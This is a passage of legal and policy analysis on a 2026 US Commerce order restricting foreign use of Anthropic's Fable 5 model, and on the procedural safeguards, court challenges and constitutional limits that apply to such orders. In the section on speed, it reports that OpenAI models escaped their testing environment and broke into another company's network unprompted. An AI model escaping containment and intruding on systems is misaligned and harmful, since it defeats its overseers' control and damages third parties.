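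Congress took the exemption from the 1979 export control statute that ECRA replaced. In the 1979 statute, Congress also declared that it wanted export rules to go out for public comment where practicable, but section 4821 contains no such declaration.

The exemption doesn't cover penalties. If Commerce had accused Anthropic of violating the June 12 letter and tried to fine it, the company would have had a right to notice and a hearing on the record. Commerce didn't have to provide either before sending the letter, even though the letter took two products off the market.

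The exemption also doesn't remove duties that ECRA itself imposes. The comment period for identifying emerging technologies still applies because it comes from section 4817, not the APA. The ban on charging a fee for considering a license application also still applies. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) uses that ban to attack the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's sales to China. Dong argues that courts can still hear a claim that BIS broke a "clear and mandatory" command in the statute. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases failed because they couldn't identify such a command.

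People can still request the government's records on the letter under the Freedom of Information Act, because that law's section of the code isn't on the list of exemptions. They probably wouldn't get much, since ECRA protects a lot of licensing information from disclosure and officials can withhold classified evidence.

Two of ECRA's remaining safeguards involve Congress. The first, section 4821(c), requires the President to notify a House committee and a Senate committee before amending the EAR and to explain the reasons. Even a minor change to a definition requires this notice. Is-informed letters don't, because they don't amend the EAR, so Commerce could use such letters to put thousands of customers under a new restriction without telling Congress first.

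The Commerce Secretary must also report to Congress by December 31 each year on how the department carried out ECRA in the previous fiscal year. The report due at the end of 2026 will cover June 2026. It must describe Commerce's efforts to comply with section 4817, including any critical technologies officials identified, so it should show whether the technology in Fable 5 was among them. But it isn't due until six months after the restrictions ended.

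### The rules for a private letter

Under Section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a license requirement through an individual notice, an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations, or a separate notice in the Federal Register. BIS's published text of the section doesn't require an individual notice to include evidence, go through other departments, or expire. The only reason BIS has to give is its finding of risk.

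Some similar provisions have stricter rules about the form of notice. Under section 744.9, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), only a particular official can give or authorize individual notice, and that official must sign a written version of any oral notice within two working days. The published text of section 744.22(b) has no such requirement. The public had no chance to object to this omission beforehand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the section in 2021 as an interim final rule without first publishing a proposal.

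BIS keeps these letters private, but section 744.22 doesn't forbid recipients from discussing them. Nvidia told investors about its letters, and Anthropic announced the June 12 order within hours. A recipient can therefore defend itself in public, but if it stays quiet, its competitors and customers have no way to learn about the letter.

A company gets more protection once it applies for a license. Under the EAR, BIS and the other departments are supposed to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President. If BIS plans to refuse, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and give the applicant 20 days to respond. If the departments disagree about an emerging technology, their joint committee can decide by majority vote under section 4822(c), so Commerce could be outvoted.

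These deadlines help only if BIS meets them. In late July, the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time. Even if BIS met the deadlines, a company that applied under section 744.22 would still face the presumption of denial.

### Appealing to the official who runs BIS

A company can also appeal. Part 756 of the EAR, *Appeals and Judicial Review*, lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice, so the deadline for the June 12 letter was July 27.

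Part 756 excludes several kinds of decision from appeal, including new regulations and requests to come off some of BIS's blacklists. It doesn't exclude is-informed letters, so Anthropic could probably have appealed. Oddly, this means the recipient of a private letter can appeal a restriction that it couldn't appeal if BIS had published it as a regulation.

The appeal would have gone to Kessler, who would have had to decide whether Lutnick, the head of the department, had made a mistake. Kessler could have delegated the decision to another BIS official, but one even more junior. Commerce might have argued that the letter wasn't an action "taken by BIS" because Lutnick had signed it. That argument would have been risky, because section 744.22(b) lets only BIS impose the requirement, and if BIS hadn't acted, the letter had no basis in that section.

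The Under Secretary decides whether to hold a hearing and must rule within a "reasonable time", with no fixed deadline. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. An appeal can take months, so it does little to help a company whose product is offline.

By appealing, Anthropic could at least have forced Commerce to explain itself, because the Under Secretary has to issue a written decision and give reasons. The right to appeal also extends beyond the company that got the letter. Anthropic's British engineers could have argued that the order affected them directly. An American subscriber would have had more trouble making that argument, because the order didn't cover Americans and Anthropic made the decision to cut them off.

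### What Congress asked and how Kessler answered

Many of the questions that four House members sent Lutnick on June 18 were about these missing safeguards. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked when and through what channel officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also asked whether the government had requested that the company pause or fix the model before ordering it to, and whether officials had shared the facts behind their concerns.

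They also asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement or grant a license, how long that would take, and who would decide. They asked whether other developers had received such letters, and whether Commerce would use notice and comment if it meant to apply the control generally. They requested answers by June 26 and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

Kessler addressed part of this at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's July 14 hearing but only when members asked. The prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered enforcement, tariffs and Chinese car software but did not mention Anthropic.

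Kessler's claim that the June 12 letter needed no interagency review is a little softer in the words S&P Global quotes: "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. That leaves room for BIS to consult other departments when it wants to. White House officials were clearly involved in June, since one of them described the talks with Anthropic to the press, but their involvement isn't the same as a formal decision by the departments that review licenses.

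Kessler's answer is correct for section 744.22, which doesn't mention other departments. Section 4823 of ECRA doesn't contradict it either. That section requires Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy secretaries about how to classify an item only if all four agree that the item is significant enough, but an is-informed letter doesn't classify anything.

The answer doesn't work for Lutnick's other legal ground, section 4817, which requires an interagency process. Lutnick combined section 4817's broad reach with the other provision's light procedural requirements, and a company could reasonably object that neither provision has both.

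Members of both parties questioned how BIS makes policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. But he also called the restrictions a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

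### Emergency orders under IEEPA

Most of IEEPA's safeguards require the President to inform or consult Congress. After declaring an emergency, the President must publish the declaration and send it to Congress. Section 1703 of title 50 also requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the emergency powers. This requirement is weak because the President decides when consultation is possible.

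IEEPA's reporting duty is firmer. The President must immediately tell Congress what the threat is, why it is unusual and extraordinary, what the government will do about it and why those steps are necessary, and must then update Congress at least every six months. If Lutnick's order had rested on IEEPA, Congress would have received a written explanation without having to ask its twelve questions.

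The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, which requires only issuing a short notice. If the President relied on an existing emergency, Congress might have no new declaration to debate.

IEEPA gives a company few procedural safeguards. The President isn't an agency under the APA, so an executive order doesn't need a comment period. Treasury is an agency, and IEEPA has no broad APA exemption like ECRA's, but Treasury normally uses the APA's foreign affairs exception to issue sanctions rules without a comment period. Anthropic wouldn't have had a right to see the evidence or respond before the order took effect. It could have applied to Treasury for a license and asked for an explanation if Treasury refused.

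### Munitions controls under the AECA

The State Department says in the ITAR that everything it does under the AECA is a foreign affairs function. Miller Mayer, a law firm, notes that Rubio repeated this position in the 2025 notice. State therefore doesn't have to publish a proposal before it adds an item to the Munitions List. It often does anyway, as with its 2024 proposal on defense services, which shows that it can take public comment on weapons controls when there is no emergency.

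The main check on a new listing is that State needs the Defense Department's agreement before it designates something as a defense article, under a 2013 executive order. Defense could have withheld its agreement if it had valued the model's military uses, but it probably wouldn't have done so in June 2026, because Hegseth had spent months in a public fight with Anthropic and, as Rozenshtein notes, celebrated the June 12 order.

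The AECA bars courts from reviewing designations, but that bar doesn't obviously cover every other decision, such as whether running a model for a customer is a defense service.

Companies have more rights when State refuses or revokes an individual license. State has to give its reasons as specifically as security and foreign policy permit, and the company has 30 days to ask for reconsideration. Companies can also appeal commodity jurisdiction decisions. As at BIS, the agency that made the original decision handles all these reviews.

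### The ICTS sequence

A ban under the ICTS rules takes much longer because Commerce has to build a case first. The steps are in part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

1. Commerce reviews the transaction and decides whether it probably meets the legal test.
2. It consults other departments, such as State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security.
3. It issues a written initial determination, which explains why the transaction meets the test and whether Commerce plans to prohibit it or allow it on conditions.
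4. The company has 30 days to respond. It can dispute the facts, submit evidence, propose ways to reduce the risk and ask for a meeting.
5. Commerce consults the other departments again. If one of them objects, the disagreement can go to the President.
6. Commerce issues a final determination and publishes the result if it prohibits the transaction.

Commerce is supposed to finish an investigation within 180 days, but the Secretary can extend the deadline in writing. The Kaspersky investigation took far longer than 180 days.

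A Chinese company that sells a chatbot in the United States would therefore see the government's reasons and have a month to answer them. Anthropic had neither right on June 12. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because officials had worried about Kaspersky for years, whereas they thought the danger from Fable 5 was immediate. But the Kaspersky case shows that Commerce can give a company a hearing even when there is secret evidence, since much of that case involved Russian intelligence.

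The ICTS office isn't set up to move quickly on AI models. Kessler told the House committee that the office was concentrating on rules for connected cars and expected a steady workload, so BIS wasn't requesting more money for it.

### The safeguards compared

The table covers what the law requires before or after an order against one company's model. Officials can always do more.

| Safeguard | ECRA | Section 744.22 letter | IEEPA | AECA | ICTS rules |
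|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notice to the company | No | No | No | No | Yes, through an initial determination |
| Public comment | Only to identify emerging technologies | No | No | No | No, for a single case |
| Interagency review | Yes, to identify emerging technologies | No | No | Defense must agree to a listing | Yes, twice |
| Stated reasons | To Congress, if BIS amends the EAR | Only the finding of risk | In the declaration and in reports to Congress | For license refusals, as far as security allows | Yes, in writing |
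| Right to respond | By commenting, for emerging technologies | By appeal, within 45 days | By applying for a license | By asking for reconsideration of a license refusal, within 30 days | Yes, within 30 days and before the ban |
| Time limit | None, though an "interim" control should be temporary | None | Emergency lapses after a year unless renewed | None for an ordinary listing | 180 days to decide, unless extended |
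| Report to Congress | Before amending the EAR, and every year | Every year, with other controls | Immediately, then every six months | 30 days before removing an item | Under the IEEPA emergency |

Officials can act fastest under the powers with the weakest safeguards, so a department in a hurry has a reason to choose one of those powers even when another fits the facts better. For example, IEEPA suits a ban on remote use better than the EAR do, but under the EAR Commerce can act with just a signed letter.

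### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had good reasons not to publish a proposal about Fable 5. Publication would have alerted hackers that a way around the safeguards existed, and the comment period would have kept the model online for at least another month while they looked for it. Publishing evidence about foreign spies can also expose the people or methods used to gather it. In an ordinary chip case, foreign buyers with advance warning can stock up before the rule takes effect.

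*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues more broadly that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI because models improve faster than agencies can write rules. An incident in July supports this argument. According to a letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. An agency that had to wait 30 days before responding to such an incident could do little about it.

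The government also says it didn't act without warning. A senior White House official said the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Harvard Law Review describes the letter as secret and "issued without warning". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic knew officials were worried but not that a worldwide order was coming. A few hours of phone calls gives a company some opportunity to respond, but that is of little use if it hasn't seen the evidence. Nobody has said publicly how much of the evidence Anthropic saw.

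Privacy can also help the recipient. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to go public. A company in that position might well prefer a private letter to a public notice describing its product as a danger to national security.

### The case against

Secrecy did very little for security in this case. Anthropic couldn't switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users without saying why, so attackers learned about the bypass on the first evening. The full letter was public within four days, but the government's reasoning stayed hidden. Officials could have given Anthropic a classified explanation and published a short summary that didn't describe the bypass.

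The need for speed applies only to the first few days, so it explains why Commerce didn't take comments before June 12, but not why the letter had no end date or why the company had no clear way to get it lifted.

Procedure also helps officials avoid mistakes. Outside experts could have helped answer the technical question of how much the bypass aided attackers. The security experts who signed the June 14 open letter asked for "an open, scientific and transparent process". Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies, so it turns to emergency controls and private pressure.

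The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that even a justified order can do harm if nobody can predict the next one. They argued that customers who fear suddenly losing an American model may turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence is thin. It is mainly that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, and share prices move for many reasons. But the worry is reasonable, especially for a hospital or a power company that can't rebuild its systems quickly. Just Security makes the related point that other developers can't tell from a private letter how to avoid getting one.

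Officials can also easily use an order without criteria to reward friends and punish critics. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company and the administration therefore agreed that someone should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to care how officials used that power because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

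The need for speed justifies sending a letter before any hearing, but not leaving out reasons, a deadline or an independent review once the model is offline, because none of those would have delayed the shutdown.

However, stricter rules for letters could push officials toward requests that involve no legal order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI called this a short-term step. There was no public order for OpenAI or its customers to appeal, and no finding for anyone to check. The senators asked the administration what legal authority it relies on when it formally or informally tells a developer to change a model, and how it records those instructions.

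## Could a court set such an order aside?

A court could set aside an order like the June 12 letter, but only on unusually narrow grounds. ECRA exempts Commerce from the APA, so a judge couldn't strike down the letter just for being unreasonable or badly explained. The challenger would have to show that Commerce broke a clear command from Congress or violated the Constitution. Free speech is probably the best argument against a ban on remote use.

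One of Anthropic's customers raised several of these issues in court, but the case ended before a judge decided whether the letter was lawful.

### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23, 2026. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer do their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

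MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects the model and its answers. Lutnick hadn't relied on IEEPA, but the argument still makes sense because Congress wrote the same limit into ECRA.

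Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case. The government hadn't responded by June 24. Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit. When reporters asked about it, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration".

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, announced this on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

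### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling would probably fix. Anthropic clearly had standing, since the letter was addressed to it and it lost customers as a result. But it was already in litigation with the Pentagon in two courts, and it was meeting officials almost daily to get the restrictions lifted. A third lawsuit might have made those talks harder.

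Customers can often sue too. Dong argues that buyers, competitors and trade associations could challenge the government's chip export deals if the deals hurt them financially. A trade association would be a useful plaintiff in a case like this one because it can sue on its members' behalf, so no member has to confront the administration alone.

The letter directly restricted Legion's Canadian developers. The government could have objected that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to cut off Legion's American staff. That objection is weak because Anthropic had no other practical way to comply. In a 2019 census case, the Supreme Court accepted an injury that depended on how other people would predictably react to a government decision.

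A British engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco would also have had standing, having lost access to a model needed for work. The engineer could have relied on the Constitution as well, which generally protects foreigners inside the United States. A developer in Vancouver would have had a harder time, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights. The developer's American employer would therefore have been a much better plaintiff.

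Even if Legion had won, the ruling might have helped only Legion. Courts usually vacate an agency's order under the APA's section on judicial review, which doesn't apply to orders issued under ECRA. The Supreme Court also decided in 2025 that an injunction generally shouldn't go further than needed to protect the people who sued. A judge could therefore have stopped Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion while leaving everyone else cut off. The judge couldn't have ordered Anthropic to restore the service, because Anthropic wasn't a party to the case, but Anthropic would presumably have wanted to restore it.

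### Does a withdrawn order leave a live case?

Federal courts don't decide disputes that no longer matter in practice. Bove (2026) reported on July 1, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. By then, Legion already had most of what it wanted from the court.

But the government can't end a lawsuit by backing down unless it shows that it isn't reasonably likely to do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the FBI had removed him from it. The FBI had said it wouldn't put him back on the list based on the information it had at the time, but the justices unanimously found that this wasn't enough.

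Lutnick promised even less than the FBI did, because he expressly kept the right to reimpose the license requirement. Kessler then told Congress that developers now know what tools the government has. Legion could therefore have made a good argument that its case was not moot.

Judges differ in how readily they believe officials who say a policy is over. Two recent cases concerned a $1.8 billion compensation fund that the Trump administration had proposed and then dropped. A judge in Washington declined to block the fund because Justice Department lawyers said it had been abandoned, according to Law360's *Judge Tells DOJ Not To 'Play Possum' On Trump Fund*. A judge in Virginia seemed unlikely to dismiss a similar case because the fund might return in another form, according to Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot*.

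A court can also hear a dispute that is over if such disputes always end too quickly for a ruling and the same plaintiff is likely to face another one. This dispute was certainly short, at eighteen days. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. That is a good policy question, but it would help Legion in court only if Legion also depended on OpenAI's models. The risk of another letter about Claude is a stronger reason to continue the case.

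For a customer, a preliminary injunction is the only remedy likely to come in time. Legion would have had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that a court couldn't repair later, and that blocking the order served the public interest. It called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to the law firm Thompson Hine, a district judge accepted a similar argument in a challenge to the IEEPA tariffs, finding that the tariffs threatened the plaintiffs' survival.

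Legion would have had trouble proving that its survival was at stake, because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. It would also have had trouble showing that blocking the order served the public interest. In 2008, the Supreme Court lifted limits on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales, because the military's needs plainly outweighed the harm.

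### What a judge can review without the APA

Dong points out that ECRA's exemption from the APA doesn't bar claims that an agency violated the Constitution. The main precedent is *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the CIA had fired an employee for being gay. The Supreme Court held that the employee couldn't use the APA to challenge the CIA director's judgment but could still bring constitutional claims, because Congress hadn't clearly ruled them out.

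A plaintiff can also argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. This is much harder to prove than an ordinary legal error, because the agency must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition in the statute", and the prohibition must be clear and mandatory. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football that rarely works.

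FedEx brought such a challenge against Commerce, which had fined it for carrying packages that contained restricted items. The company argued that it couldn't check the contents of every package. It lost in the trial court in 2020 and in the D.C. Circuit in 2022. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, takes the case as evidence that courts will generally uphold export decisions that serve a legitimate security interest.

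But the FedEx case doesn't settle the dispute over the June 12 letter. FedEx objected to a rule that made it liable for its customers' packages even if it didn't know what was inside, while Anthropic would be objecting to an order that took its own product off the market. Still, any appeal in the Legion case would have gone to the D.C. Circuit, which would have followed the same demanding test.

That test weakens the critics' favorite argument, that using a model remotely isn't an export. A judge might agree that Commerce has misread the word "release" and still leave the letter in force, because misreading a definition isn't the same as breaking a specific prohibition.

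Section 4817's requirement for public comment comes closer to a clear command, but Commerce would argue that Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22, is enough by itself. The limits in section 744.22 come from a regulation rather than a statute. Courts normally make agencies follow their own rules, but it's uncertain how far they would do so under this test.

Legion's argument about informational materials fits the test best, because ECRA's limit on restricting them is a specific prohibition that applies to both of Lutnick's grounds. But it would be difficult to show that the limit clearly covers an AI model's answers, which no court has decided. The argument would probably be stronger for written explanations than for the model itself.

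The APA doesn't cover the President, but courts can still decide whether an IEEPA order exceeds the statute, as the Supreme Court did with tariffs. When Treasury or Commerce carries out such an order, including under the ICTS rules, courts can usually review the department's actions under the APA too. The AECA bars courts from reviewing Munitions List decisions, but not from hearing constitutional claims. When Phil Karn sued over his encryption disk, a judge in Washington refused to review its listing as a munition but considered his free-speech claim and rejected it in 1996.

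### Reading the law without deference

Judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's experience.

*Loper Bright* may not help a company much in a challenge under ECRA, because the Court based its decision on the APA's section on judicial review, which ECRA excludes. A company could reply that deciding what the law means was a judge's job long before Congress passed the APA. That reply is sound, but the company would still have to show that Commerce had broken a clear command.

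The Court also accepted that Congress can deliberately leave some decisions to an agency. ECRA does this by requiring Commerce to establish "appropriate" controls. A judge should decide, for example, whether the agencies must identify a technology first, but would probably let officials decide how strict a control should be.

Much of the remote-access dispute depends on the word "release", which BIS's regulations also define. *Loper Bright* was about statutes, so courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), but only if the reading is official, carefully considered and not an unfair surprise. Commerce would struggle to meet that standard, since BIS's published opinions support the opposite reading and Lutnick didn't explain the change.

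According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress has in effect approved BIS's practice of treating a release inside the United States as an export, but Commerce probably can't extend this to cloud services by borrowing from Treasury's sanctions rules, because those rest on a different statute. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to take that difference seriously.

### The major questions doctrine

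A company could argue that Lutnick claimed an extraordinary power, which requires clear permission from Congress under the major questions doctrine. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described Lutnick as stretching laws about technology transfers to cover "the mere usage" of AI models. If Lutnick was right, Commerce could decide which foreigners may use any advanced American AI product, even though Congress never debated that power.

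Mark and Scher believe the doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. That seems likely for a permanent system covering the whole industry. Commerce would have a better defense for a temporary order covering two models, because Congress passed ECRA to control sensitive technology.

Officials could also argue that the doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. Chief Justice Roberts applied it to tariffs the following year, but a majority of the justices didn't join him on that point.

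The doctrine is also hard to reconcile with the test for *ultra vires* claims. Under the doctrine, Commerce loses unless Congress clearly gave it the power, but under the *ultra vires* test it wins unless Congress clearly prohibited what it did. If ECRA doesn't address remote access to AI, the result depends on which test the judge applies.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The most useful precedent for Anthropic is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. Citing national security, President Obama ordered it to sell them.

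The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had violated Ralls's rights by not showing it the unclassified evidence or giving it a chance to respond. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure.

Anthropic could argue that it deserved at least as much. It had built the models and signed contracts with paying customers, and the letter contained no evidence it could answer. Officials would presumably point to their earlier talks with the company, but those talks would help their case only if they had told Anthropic what the unclassified evidence was.

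Commerce would also argue that it hadn't taken any property. Ralls had to give up its projects, while Anthropic kept its models and could legally sell them to Americans. Courts have long held that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreigners. Cremean notes that the trial judge in the FedEx case thought "strictly economic burdens" didn't involve a fundamental right. Cremean also cites a 1991 appeals court decision that export rules didn't violate due process even though they gave defendants no statutory way to challenge them.

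These objections are serious, but they don't rule out a claim based on *Ralls*. A person can be entitled to notice before losing property even if the right at stake isn't fundamental. Mark and Scher, who consider due process a minor obstacle to AI licensing, still advise the government to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose product is already on sale has a stronger claim than one waiting for permission to release a model.

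Legion's due process claim would have been weaker than Anthropic's. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off their home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A judge could say the same about customers who lose access to a chatbot, even if they have a contract.

In an emergency, the government can often act first and hold a hearing soon afterward. Due process is therefore a better argument against keeping the order in force for weeks than against imposing it on June 12. Even if Anthropic won on due process, the model might not be back for long, because Commerce could show Anthropic the unclassified evidence, consider its response and issue the same order again.

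### What the encryption cases decided

The most relevant free-speech cases come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the EAR's encryption rules were a prior restraint, since people had to get the government's permission before speaking. The panel found the restraint unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse and applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court.

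Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said courts should consider what a program can do when they assess the government's reasons for controlling it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the government's controls were lawful.

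Neither case settled the issue. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and Commerce then loosened its rules.

The two decisions offer little protection for model weights. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, because weights direct a machine and nobody uses them to discuss ideas. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model but not the weights that training produces. They also mention a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand.

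### Is using a model protected speech?

A model's answers have a much better claim to First Amendment protection than its weights do. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but they think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with one. The amendment also protects people's right to receive information. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Because the American readers had their own rights, the foreign authors' rights didn't matter.

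Legion could have argued that the order stopped its American staff from using a writing and research tool, and the French student in Boston could have made the same argument. Anthropic could also argue that it has a right to send information to people abroad, though a judge might see the company as selling a service rather than expressing a view.

Mark and Scher would treat a license requirement for access to a model as an administrative prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful, but it normally needs four safeguards:

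- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Lutnick's letter was weak on all four. He set no criteria for approval, and the presumption of denial put the burden on Anthropic. BIS's deadlines for deciding applications allow 90 days or more, and ECRA removes ordinary court review. These would be serious defects if a judge accepted that using a chatbot is protected speech.

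The government's best response is that Lutnick's letter restricted a tool rather than a message, since it applied no matter what foreigners asked Fable 5. Courts are more lenient with rules that don't depend on what people say, and may not insist on all four safeguards. But even under the more lenient test, a rule shouldn't restrict much more speech than it needs to, and this one covered even a Canadian's questions about mortgage law, which have no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence.

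Commerce could have limited the order to instructions for hacking. That would have spared the Canadian but made the order depend on content, so the government would have needed a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn order. Mark and Scher think a restriction aimed at specific dangers could pass this test. A narrow order might face a stricter test than the June 12 letter and still have a better chance of being upheld.

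The two most useful precedents on aid to foreigners support different conclusions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government didn't have to show that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this would help officials who fear future AI-assisted attacks. But the ban in *Holder* covered groups the government had named, while Lutnick's letter covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

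The other case concerned the sanctions President Trump imposed on the International Criminal Court in 2025 under IEEPA. Two law professors sued because they faced penalties under the order for helping the court's prosecutors. In *Rona v. Trump* (2025), a federal judge in New York found that the order restricted speech based on its content and failed the strictest test. The judge barred officials other than the President from enforcing the penalties against the professors, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rona v. Trump*. The case shows that a sanction on services can still violate the First Amendment, though a law professor's advice is more clearly speech than a chatbot subscription.

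Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, as it did successfully in San Francisco over the Pentagon's designation. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported Judge Lin's finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Just Security wrote in June that the earlier dispute had led some people to suspect that Commerce was singling the company out too. But this was only a suspicion, whereas Lin had evidence of Pentagon officials' motives. Commerce was also responding to a real bypass, and it lifted its order within three weeks.

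### How much will judges defer on national security?

Judges rarely second-guess officials' predictions about foreign threats. Cremean gives the usual reason, that such decisions call for expert analysis, and lists export cases that the government won. In many of them, people charged with breaking export rules argued that the rules were too vague. These cases show that courts take export controls seriously, but they are weaker evidence on whether an agency can create a new worldwide control by letter.

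The case for deference is also stronger on questions of fact than on questions of law. A judge would probably accept Commerce's view that a foreign spy agency wanted Fable 5, perhaps after reading secret evidence that Anthropic's lawyers couldn't see. But whether section 744.22 lets Commerce cut off a hospital in Canada is a legal question, and officials have no special authority to answer it.

The two Pentagon rulings show how much can depend on the judges. Lin found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, while the D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's security concerns, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The Pentagon was choosing its own supplier in that case, and a court should be less willing to defer when the government cuts off the public's access to a product. Still, Legion had sued in Washington, where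 appeals go to the same appeals court and only the Supreme Court can overturn its rulings.

### The best argument against each power

The table assumes an order that bars foreigners from using an American company's model remotely, as Anthropic understood the June 12 letter to do.

| Power | Strongest argument against the order | Government's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA, section 4817 | The agencies must identify a technology, with public comment, before Commerce controls it | A letter is an "interim" control that can come before the full process |
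| Section 744.22 | The order restricts the speech of people with no link to military intelligence | Spies can hide among anonymous users, and the order doesn't depend on what anyone says |
| IEEPA | The statute exempts information, which includes most answers | Hands-on technical work is a service, not information |
| AECA | Licensing every conversation is a prior restraint | State is controlling what a weapon can do, not what people say |
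| ICTS rules | An American developer has no tie to a foreign adversary | Commerce might find a tie through a component or staff, but this is weak |

Several of these arguments are much weaker if an order covers only the weights. Sending weights abroad is clearly an export, and weights are harder to defend as speech or information. Anthropic could still demand to see the unclassified evidence and object that the agencies had skipped a required step. But Legion would have had few grounds to sue, because its developers had never had access to the weights.

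## What have lawmakers and officials proposed in place of one-off letters?

Lawmakers and officials have proposed several alternatives, but none has replaced the one-off letter as a way to restrict an AI model. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access that would strengthen the legal basis for letters like Lutnick's. The White House relies on voluntary testing, backed by the threat of export controls. Anthropic and others want a law that would let the government block a dangerous model under published rules, but Congress hasn't passed one.

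### The Remote Access Security Act

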